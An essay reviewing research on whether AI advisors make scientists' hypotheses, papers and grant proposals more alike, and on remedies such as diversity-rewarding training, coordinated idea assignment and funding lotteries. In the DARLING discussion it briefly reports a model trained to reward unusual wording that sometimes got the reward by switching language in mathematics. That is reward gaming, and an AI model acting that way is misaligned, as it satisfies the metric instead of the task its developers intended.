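Critics doubt that people will let themselves become the same. The article in 科技日报 reports that the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi points out that during globalization the number of languages has fallen, but new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. The article adds that people want to be distinctive, and that many now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

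This is a good reason to doubt predictions of complete uniformity, but it applies better to style than to belief. Someone can remove every chatbot-sounding phrase from an essay and keep the chatbot's conclusion. People also want their beliefs to be true more than they want them to be unusual. Scientists' wish to be first affects their choice of projects more than their beliefs.

### Shared advice on diagnoses, health claims and forecasts

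For people whose job is to judge cases correctly, the important question is whether shared advice makes them wrong on the same cases. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that AI advice made people's errors less similar. It compared people who had no AI with people who had AI advice during diagnosis, during training, or during both. The score for error similarity was 47.1 without AI and 25.7 with advice during diagnosis.

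Participants without AI already shared many mistakes. They were right 67.8% of the time, and simulated committees that took a majority vote were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% they would have reached if their errors had been independent. The AI probably helped with some of the cases that misled nearly everyone, leaving errors that differed more from person to person. The score may have fallen partly because there were fewer errors overall, but committees also gained more from voting when their members had AI advice during diagnosis. Advice given only during training had a much smaller effect, reducing the score to 41.3.

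This depends on the AI being right where people tend to be wrong. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) tested the opposite case by giving people false advice about health claims. For three of the claims, most people were right before the advice but wrong when the AI gave a plausible explanation for its false verdict. A verdict with no explanation reversed none of these majorities, and a visibly flawed explanation reversed one. The danger may therefore be greater with current models, which give fluent reasons for almost anything, although the participants were not specialists and could not easily check the claims.

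Seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd's forecasts less varied and less accurate, but at least everyone knows that it has happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that a single AI that many forecasters consult privately is a new kind of social influence. Someone who collects forecasts from a hundred people who have never spoken to one another may count them as independent when most of them have asked the same model. A funder who asks a hundred laboratory leaders whether hypothesis A is correct may make the same mistake.

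## What the publication and grant record shows

Records of scientists' papers and grant proposals go back decades. If premise 3 is right that people who take similar advice come to work on similar things, these records should show it. Unlike short experiments, they cover real decisions by specialists whose careers depend on them. But AI use was not randomly assigned, so any difference between scientists who use it and those who don't could have another cause.

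### Papers that use AI methods

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) found that papers using AI cover a range of topics almost 5% narrower than other papers do. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI methods appear.

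To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences alongside ordinary papers. They then used its classifications to find other venues that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again on papers from those. Experts labelled a sample of papers without seeing the model's classifications. Measured against their labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 means it caught every AI paper and flagged no others. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

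Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the others.

Some of this gap could come from how the study classifies scientists. It counts them as AI users if they have published an AI paper, and those who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose half of all scientists publish one paper a year, the other half publish five, and AI has no effect on how much they publish. If each paper has a 1% chance of using AI, after ten years the AI users will average 4.2 papers a year and everyone else 2.6. That is well short of a threefold gap, and Hao and colleagues also found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers. AI methods probably do help people's careers, which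 gives scientists a reason to adopt them whatever the effect on their field.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned papers into embeddings and calculated the "diameter" of the region covered by a sampled batch. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Chatbots smoothing the wording of papers is unlikely to explain the difference, since most of the period studied came before chatbots.

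However, most of the AI in this study did not advise anyone. The most common methods include principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old that condenses many measurements into a few, and neural networks that classify images. A geologist who trains a network to recognise minerals counts as using AI, but one who asks ChatGPT what to study and then does ordinary fieldwork doesn't, unless the paper's title or abstract mentions it. Hao and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same narrowing in papers since 2023, but they acknowledge that their method misses unmentioned uses of AI.

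The narrowing may come from the data these methods need. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact, but was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Suppose hypothesis A about the disease concerns genes, which fill large public databases, and hypothesis B concerns an infection for which only a few hospitals have samples. Papers that use machine learning will mostly be about A, even if no AI model recommended it to anyone. This is less like the influence of a shared advisor than like Messeri and Crockett's monoculture of knowing, in which researchers favour questions that suit their tools.

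Whether the field loses anything depends on what those researchers would have done without AI. If they would have worked on B, AI has drawn them away from it. If they would have studied A with older methods, AI has changed only their methods. Comparing AI papers with other papers can't distinguish these cases. Papers that rely on any one method, such as electron microscopy, probably cover less ground than papers in general, so a better comparison would be with papers that use some other new technique.

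The result also describes only AI papers, not science as a whole. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, so only about one in 18,000 randomly chosen pairs would consist of two AI papers, and similarity among them could hardly affect the average for all of science. That could change, because the share of AI papers has grown at least tenfold in every discipline since 1980.

### Less contact between papers

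Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work around a popular result but have little contact with one another.

Weak contact can help a community in Zollman's model by stopping it from abandoning an option too early, but only when people are pursuing different options. Hao and colleagues, however, argue that the disconnected papers are sometimes near-duplicates. Among pairs of papers that cite the same work, the closest pairs without a citation between them were 76.5% closer together than the closest pairs with one. This comparison may be misleading, because the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pairs in a larger group tend to be closer. The typical pair without a citation was 18% further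 apart than the typical pair with one.

Popular tools could also explain the lack of citations between papers that cite the same AI work. A program that predicts protein shapes will attract citations from people who study cancer, crops and industrial enzymes, and they have little reason to cite one another. Papers that cite an AI paper span a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than those that cite a non-AI paper, which fits this explanation.

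### Papers written since ChatGPT

Chatbots became common only after November 2022, so comparing papers from before and after that date is a more direct test. According to 科技日报, an analysis of more than 400,000 articles in Web of Science, a database of academic journals, found that authors published more articles each after ChatGPT's release and that the articles became more similar in content and style. The newspaper doesn't name the study, but it is probably *Creative Scar without Generative AI* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues cite that paper, which comes from the team that gave students ChatGPT for five days and then took it away.

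A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Bao and colleagues' analysis of 39 million papers has the same weakness. For example, ChatGPT itself became a popular research topic, which would make articles more alike even if none of their authors used it. The growth in output could also make articles more alike. If a team now writes three articles about a project that would once have produced one, the three will resemble each other even though the research hasn't changed.

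Better English is another possible cause. *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025) analysed 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 and compared AI-assisted papers from non-English-speaking countries with unassisted ones. After ChatGPT's release, the assisted papers grew steadily closer in style to papers by US-based authors. The effect was strongest for teams whose members all came from one country with a language very different from English. If a laboratory in Japan and another in Turkey both use AI to polish their papers, the papers will become more alike even if they are about different subjects.

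This study used embeddings to measure style, while others use them to measure content. Liu and colleagues used sentence embeddings in the student experiment, and if they measured the Web of Science articles in the same way, some of the increase could be stylistic. AI can have a large effect on style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that the variance in text complexity fell by 21% to 50% when language models polished or rewrote texts.

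### Grant proposals

A grant proposal is closer than a finished paper to the moment when a laboratory chooses between A and B. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied proposals to two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other basic science. They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large universities and added the public abstracts of 131,000 awards. The grants had start dates from 2021 to 2025.

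They estimated AI use from the frequency of words. They took abstracts from 2021, before chatbots were common, and had an OpenAI model rewrite them. Comparing the two versions showed how often each word appears in human and AI-modified text. Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI-modified ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, about a tenth of those sentences are probably AI-modified, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The real method combines many words.

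Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many abstracts showed almost no sign of AI, while in another large group, around 10% to 15% of sentences showed signs of it. The method detects AI's effect on wording, so it misses a scientist who takes an idea from a chatbot and writes the proposal unaided.

Qian and colleagues then measured each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts by this distance. They compared each investigator's grants only with others by the same person, which rules out the explanation that AI users are more conventional scientists. When an investigator's estimated AI use was high (at the 75th percentile) instead of low (at the 25th), an NSF award ranked about five percentile points lower for distinctiveness and an NIH award about four. An NSF award that would have ranked at the 50th percentile would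 thus rank at about the 45th. Distinctiveness also declined in the confidential proposals.

The shift is modest, but wording doesn't seem to explain it. Qian and colleagues found that the AI-rewritten abstracts from 2021 had almost the same average distinctiveness as the originals. Those rewrites preserved the content, whereas applicants who ask a chatbot to make a proposal more convincing may accept changes to its aims as well as its sentences. But that would be a change in content.

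The greater difficulty is that investigators choose when to use AI. Suppose a scientist writes two proposals, one to extend a project the agency already funds and one for an untested idea. The scientist lets AI draft much of the extension, because it is routine, and writes the other unaided. The AI-assisted proposal will be closer to recently funded work even though AI did not change the science. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe their results as correlations. The titles of Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) and Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* both present AI as the cause, which the correlations do not establish.

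Investigators also seem to have stayed in their own areas. Their proposals with more AI use were no further from their earlier proposals than their proposals with less AI use were. The distance would probably be larger if AI had persuaded many specialists in B to switch to A. Scientists seem more likely to have kept their lines of research and proposed versions that resembled what the agency had been funding. A field could lose variety that way, but it would lose the more unusual projects within each line before it lost B altogether.

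### Success at one agency but not the other

At NIH, high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than low use, and with about 5% more papers from funded projects. There was no reliable increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no significant relationship between AI use and either funding or papers. The paper counts cover only the first year or two after an award, so they are weak evidence about major discoveries, which often take longer.

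Reviewers' tastes might explain the difference. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that can produce several papers, and that AI helps applicants fit this pattern. They call this speculative. The agencies also fund different subjects, but the contrast in later papers remained when they looked only at biomedical and clinical research. Extending an existing project could also account for the NIH results, since such a project may look safer to reviewers and produce papers sooner, but this wouldn't explain why NSF is different.

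Reviewers can't have directly caused all of the narrowing, because it appears in proposals that no reviewer had yet seen. However, applicants may anticipate what reviewers like. If they do, AI may be helping them appeal to reviewers, which they already wanted to do, and scientists who learned what reviewers like from successful colleagues would converge too.

### Narrowing without an advisor

Fields can narrow sharply without advice from an AI model. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.18 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they took the ten most characteristic keywords from every abstract and calculated how unequally the field's attention was spread across them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if all keywords are used equally and approaches 1 if a single keyword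 accounts for nearly all use.

The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI grew from 40% to over 55% of computer-science papers in the same period. Authors moved between AI, systems research and theory 918,862 times, and 53.81% of those moves were into AI. A high share is partly to be expected because AI is the largest of the three areas, but more people moved into AI than out of it every year.

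ChatGPT can't have started a change that began five years before its release. A more natural explanation is that people saw something working, or attracting money and citations, and each decided to join in. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology after the breakthrough in cryo-electron microscopy, a new way of imaging frozen molecules that spread without AI recommending it. Chatbots may have added to the concentration in computer science since 2022, but these data don't show by how much.

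The keyword measure also has weaknesses. A larger field uses more rare words, which can make the distribution look more unequal. But the field also grew before 2017 without a similar rise in inequality, so growth is probably not the main cause. Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out. Researchers who work on translation, image labeling or protein modeling can all write about Transformers now, so their methods are more alike, but their problems may not be.

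Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one could come from. They treat each noun in an abstract as an idea, and count it as established if at least ten papers use it in two successive years. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and again after the Transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of ideas in use also eventually fell below the level where it had seemed to be settling. The drop was small after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer. Nouns are a crude stand-in for ideas, since an idea can survive under a new name. Lu and colleagues also say it is too early to judge the cycle that began with large language models.

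A field may need to concentrate on a method that works. For Zollman, diversity should eventually give way to agreement, and Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. They worry about what remains once the successful approach stops producing results. After most of the field discarded the approach that now dominates AI, a minority kept working on it for decades, much like the five laboratories that keep working on B.

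Reviewers could make a research fashion last longer. Several computer-science conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of them prolific. The rule gave the prolific scientists more influence over what was published, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. Lu and colleagues chose the simulation's parameters by hand, so it shows only that the effect is possible. This would be another way for a field's papers to become more alike without anyone consulting an AI model.

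### How to isolate the advisor

Ninety-five of a hundred laboratories might work on hypothesis A because it is fashionable or because a shared AI advisor recommended it. These causes can also reinforce each other, since a model trained on recent papers may recommend whatever is popular. But they should produce different patterns in the publication and grant record.

| | Shared fashion | Shared advisor |
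|---|---|---|
| When narrowing begins | After a visible success | After people start to consult the model |
| Who converges | Anyone who hears of the success | Mainly people who use the model, at least at first |
| Where it happens | Around the successful approach | Wherever the model favours one answer |
| If the model's recommendation changes | Little happens | Users' new projects change too |

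Qian and colleagues come closest to testing the second row, because they compare the same people's projects with more and less AI use. But they don't know what the AI suggested, so they can't tell whether proposals moved towards its suggestions or were conventional from the start.

A rule change might help. In July 2025, NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original work. If AI use then fell at NIH but not at NSF, researchers could check whether NIH proposals became more distinctive while NSF proposals didn't. But some applicants might still get their ideas from a chatbot and remove only the telltale words, so estimated use would fall even though the advice continued.

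New versions of a model offer a better way to test whether its advice matters. Researchers could ask successive versions which hypothesis to pursue in each of several hundred fields, and look for fields where the recommendation changed from A to B. If the advice matters, scientists who use the model should start more projects on B after the change than scientists in the same field who don't use it. The comparison has to be within a field because the recommendation may have changed due to evidence that everyone has seen. The study would need records of who asked for advice, and would have to follow their projects.

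The cleanest design would assign advice at random. A funder could invite laboratories in many separate fields to apply for small grants and assign each field to one of three conditions: no AI advice on what to study, a model that recommends the same project to every laboratory, or an equally good model that spreads its recommendations over several promising projects. Comparing results under the two kinds of advice would separate the effect of sharing an advisor from the effect of using AI at all.

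The funder would have to assign whole fields rather than single laboratories, because laboratories without AI might copy the work of those with it. Diversity is a property of the group, so a hundred laboratories in one field provide only one measurement of it. The main outcome should again be the number of plausible hypotheses with enough laboratories to test them. The study would have to run for several years, since a laboratory that accepts a grant for A may return to B when the grant ends.

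## Ways to preserve disagreement while using shared advisors

A model that spreads its recommendations over several projects would help remedy premature convergence, and it would also be a useful experimental condition. Other remedies change how developers train the advisor, how people consult it, or what funders pay for. All of these remedies have drawbacks, which in some cases outweigh the benefits.

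### Training and prompting for varied answers

Training on people's ratings tends to make a model's answers more alike, so developers could change the training to reward diversity as well as quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to a request, and a second program groups the answers that mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. The answer's reward is its quality rating multiplied by its diversity score.

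Suppose six of the eight answers say that hypothesis A explains the disease, one says B and one blames the phase of the moon. If A and B both rate 0.8 for quality and the moon answer rates 0.1, each A answer gets a reward of 0.8 × 2/7, or 0.23, while the B answer gets 0.8 and the moon answer 0.1. Training will make B more common but not the moon answer, whose low quality outweighs its rarity. If B rated only 0.6 and nothing else affected training, the rewards for A and B would be equal when the model recommended A about 57% of the time. Training on quality alone would push it towards recommending A every time.

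Training a small Meta model on quality alone cut the average number of distinct answers to a request from 5.28 to 2.08, while training it with DARLING gave 5.49. DARLING also raised the win rate in a standard comparison of answer quality from 49% to 55%, though it did slightly worse on a set of hard requests. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording instead of unusual meaning, the model produced only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, it sometimes got that reward by switching to another language.

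These tests covered everyday requests, creative writing and competition mathematics. For an unsolved disease, nobody yet knows whether B deserves the same rating as A, and a rating program that undervalued B would still hold it back.

Users can ask for variety themselves, which is easier, but Li and colleagues cite evaluations in which such prompts often lowered quality. Prompts can also reduce variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), product ideas became much less diverse after a model reworked them to be bolder, because many ended up with similar features, particularly scents. Having people guide the exploration of the problem worked much better, though people without AI still had the most diverse ideas. A list of five hypotheses also helps the field only if laboratories choose different ones, since all hundred will work on A if they receive the same list and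 start at the top.

### An advisor that keeps rival theories apart

An advisor could also report what each hypothesis predicts without saying which one to believe. The simulation in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) separates these two kinds of information. Its scientists consider the phlogiston theory of combustion, which predicts that burning objects lose mass because they release a substance, and the oxygen theory, which predicts that they gain mass.

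Under each theory, a scientist estimates the extent of combustion, the uptake of gas and the change in mass. The scientist also assigns each theory a probability. An observation changes both the estimates and the probabilities. If the oxygen theory made the observation twice as probable as the phlogiston theory did, the odds in favour of the oxygen theory double, for example from 1:3 to 2:3. Scientists can share their estimates, their probabilities for the theories, or both.

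In one simulation of 600 rounds, 24 scientists saw objects lose mass for the first 80 rounds and then begin to gain it. From then on, four scientists saw all the evidence clearly, while the other twenty got only very weak evidence about gas and mass. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory when everyone shared support, but not when support wasn't shared. Sharing only estimates made their predictions modestly better, but they changed theory even more slowly than with no communication. When everyone shared both, the twenty switched sooner and predicted better than when everyone shared only support.

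In another experiment, objects gained mass throughout. Half of the scientists measured only gas uptake, for which both theories initially make the same prediction, and half measured only mass. When the scientists shared their estimates but kept their support for the theories private, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they shared their support, both groups came to favour oxygen.

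This suggests that an advisor could give every laboratory the same predictions without drawing them all to one hypothesis, as long as it did not reveal which one it favoured. A field might want only the predictions while evidence is thin, and the advisor's favoured hypothesis later. The drawback is that scientists may keep favouring the wrong theory, as half of them did in the same experiment.

Hallgren and colleagues recommend that an AI for science be able to hold several theories and communicate both kinds of belief, but they say they haven't shown that this improves discovery. Their scientists don't choose experiments, and both theories always remain available, so nobody can abandon the better one too early. The support that spread in these experiments also happened to be correct. If early results had misled the best-informed scientists, sharing support would probably have spread their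 mistake just as well.

### Spreading suggestions over a community

When laboratories consult an advisor separately, nobody notices if they all get the same suggestion. Varying the advice at random is a crude solution, and in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations it helped on fewer problems than advice that suited each team. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DivAlign, a system that aims for both variety and fit, and takes account of what it has already suggested to others.

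DivAlign uses a language model to write a profile of each researcher from their biography and papers, then to propose five research directions. The model scores each direction's fit by whether the researcher could carry it out, engage critically with the literature, and learn something new. A program then assigns one direction to each researcher. It lowers each direction's fit score by 0.2 times that direction's similarity to the closest one already assigned.

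Suppose project A has a fit score of 0.80 for a laboratory and a similarity of 0.9 to another laboratory's project. Its final score is 0.80 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.62. If project B has a fit score of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4, its final score is 0.75 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.67, so the laboratory gets B.

Xu and colleagues tested this on the records of 95 AI researchers in five subfields. When each researcher got their best-fitting direction, its similarity to the closest direction given to anyone else averaged 0.663. DivAlign reduced this to 0.608, while the average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. Sixteen experienced AI researchers compared sets of five directions without knowing their source. They preferred DivAlign's sets more often than those from a simpler prompt, for both quality and variety. A stronger language model, used without coordination, gave directions that were more alike, at 0.689.

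The loss of fit was tiny, but there was little to lose, since the best of five directions scored barely higher than a single direction generated alone (0.774 against 0.772). A second model scored the same candidates and gave the top score to the same one for only 31% of researchers, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Nobody has yet pursued the directions to see whether they were any good.

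DivAlign also penalises any overlap, but a fair test of B may need several laboratories. DivAlign works only if one system keeps a record of what it has told everyone. That would be hard to arrange when laboratories use different companies' models or keep their plans secret.

### Judging first and asking later

A laboratory can protect its own judgment, even with its current advisor, by having researchers record their conclusions before they see the advisor's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings straight away, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded one agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's findings, and they took no longer to complete the task.

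The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of this independence was a mistake. But radiologists who saw its findings first were only marginally more accurate, because they also accepted more of its errors. People may keep their first answer partly because they feel sure of it. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

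Recorded judgments are more useful if somebody acts on the disagreements. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person makes the decision when the two disagree. They calculated how it would have performed on ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as cancer diagnosis and spotting false headlines. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who decided after receiving the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

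When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake. A medical case needs a decision, but a research field doesn't have to settle every dispute this way. If a group leader has recorded a judgment in favour of B and the AI favours A, a funder could treat the disagreement as a reason to test both.

Delaying consultation can also reduce the AI's influence on ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim. Half used GPT-4 from the start, and half wrote at least three ideas of their own before using it. The delayed group's ideas overlapped less with the model's, scoring 0.65 against 0.90 on a measure based on shared words. Some of that difference follows from the study's design, because the delayed group wrote its first ideas before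 seeing the model's. The variety within each person's list was about the same in both groups, and the study didn't measure variety between people, which matters more to a field.

Groups that wait too long to use an AI advisor can lose the benefit of its help. In Huang, Yu and colleagues' *Too Late to Prune* (2026), 148 teams of three students designed products, with 15 minutes to search for ideas and then 15 to select and develop the best. Teams that had an AI model during the search began selecting with about 20 ideas, compared with about 4 for teams without one. Experts rated their proposals 0.62 standard deviations higher than those of teams that got the model only during selection. The late teams did not do detectably better than teams with no AI, and their proposals were no more varied than the early teams' proposals.

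The two experiments are compatible, because everyone in Qin and colleagues' study used the model before any formal selection. Together they suggest that a laboratory should write down its own hypotheses, consult the model, and then choose. Huang and colleagues also gave some of the early teams a standing warning against overreliance. The share of their sentences that closely matched the AI's text fell from 65% to 47%, with no detectable change in quality, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

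What people ask the model to do may also matter. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less diverse when the model made suggestions or led the conversation, unlike when it asked them questions.

### What institutions can do

A funder can support research on a hypothesis even if every laboratory would rather follow the AI model's advice. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare ways to keep competing hypotheses under study. They ask whether each method would test the options fairly without spending too long on poor ones, whether scientists could use it in practice, and whether it would be ethical.

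Limiting communication meets these standards poorly. Scientists want to share their work, and restricting sharing brings little benefit on easy problems. Wu and O'Connor warn that most mechanisms that preserve diversity also slow agreement, and that overly strong ones can split a community permanently. Outsiders can exploit the delay. Tobacco companies, for example, funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

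Temporarily isolating research groups can help preserve disagreement. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project each produced an image of a black hole from the same data before they compared results. Laboratories could similarly consult different AI models, or none, until an agreed date.

Wu and O'Connor prefer to preserve disagreement through funding. Most money would go to the most promising theories, with smaller amounts reserved for rivals. Laboratories with specialised equipment could get long grants, so that some keep working on B without anyone having to switch back and forth. This takes money and a funder with enough influence over the field. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared several ways to avoid premature convergence in simulations and found that gains in accuracy often required a lot of resources. A grant for B should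 therefore have a review date and a stated result that would end it.

Wu and O'Connor suggest a weighted lottery among good proposals when experts disagree about which theories are promising. If a model gives sensible odds for different projects but recommends the top-rated one to everyone, a funder can still use those odds to weight a lottery.

Doctors should enrol patients in a medical trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. While doctors disagree, a funder can pay each group to test the treatment it prefers. If a shared advisor convinces nearly all of them that treatment A is better than treatment B, a trial of B may become unethical as well as unpopular, so a field might have to run its trials before its members agree.

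Using models from several companies is easy, raises few ethical problems and would hardly delay agreement. But it adds little diversity, because leading models share many of their errors. It would probably add more if different laboratories relied on different models. If each laboratory instead asked all the models and followed the majority, every laboratory would get the same answer.

### Who pays for variety

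Many of these remedies require somebody to give up the answer that looks best for them. Suppose the advisor correctly estimates that hypothesis A is 90% likely and hypothesis B 10%. Each laboratory working on the correct hypothesis has a 5% chance of finding the cause, independently of the others, and those that find it split the credit. The table shows what happens as more of the hundred laboratories work on B.

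| Laboratories on B | Chance that somebody finds the cause | Expected share of credit, each laboratory on A | Expected share of credit, each laboratory on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 0.89% | 0.50% for the first to switch |
| 10 | 93.1% | 0.99% | 0.40% |
| 29 | 95.4% | 1.23% | 0.27% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 1.66% | 0.18% |

The field does best when about 29 of the hundred laboratories work on B, but no laboratory gains by being the first to switch. So all hundred stay on A, even though nobody has made a mistake or received bad advice. For 29 laboratories to be content working on B, a funder would have to make success there more than four times as rewarding as success on A.

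Competition for credit sometimes helps. If every laboratory on the correct hypothesis were certain to find the cause, splitting the credit would draw about ten of them to B, because B would be less crowded. Wu and O'Connor cite models by Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens in which credit spreads scientists over different projects, but note that the resulting division may not be the best. As in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, scientists may still leave too much of the exploring to others.

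Voluntary remedies are most likely to last when users give up little by adopting them. Writing down a diagnosis took the radiologists no extra time, and DARLING improved most measures of quality as well as variety. An advisor that sends some laboratories to B while rating A far more likely is less likely to last. A laboratory that gets B can ask again or switch to a competitor's model that recommends A, and a company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to keep recommending B. The advisor would also mislead its users if it hid its reasons. It could tell them openly that A is more likely but that too few laboratories are testing B, and a grant for work on B would give laboratories a reason to accept the recommendation.
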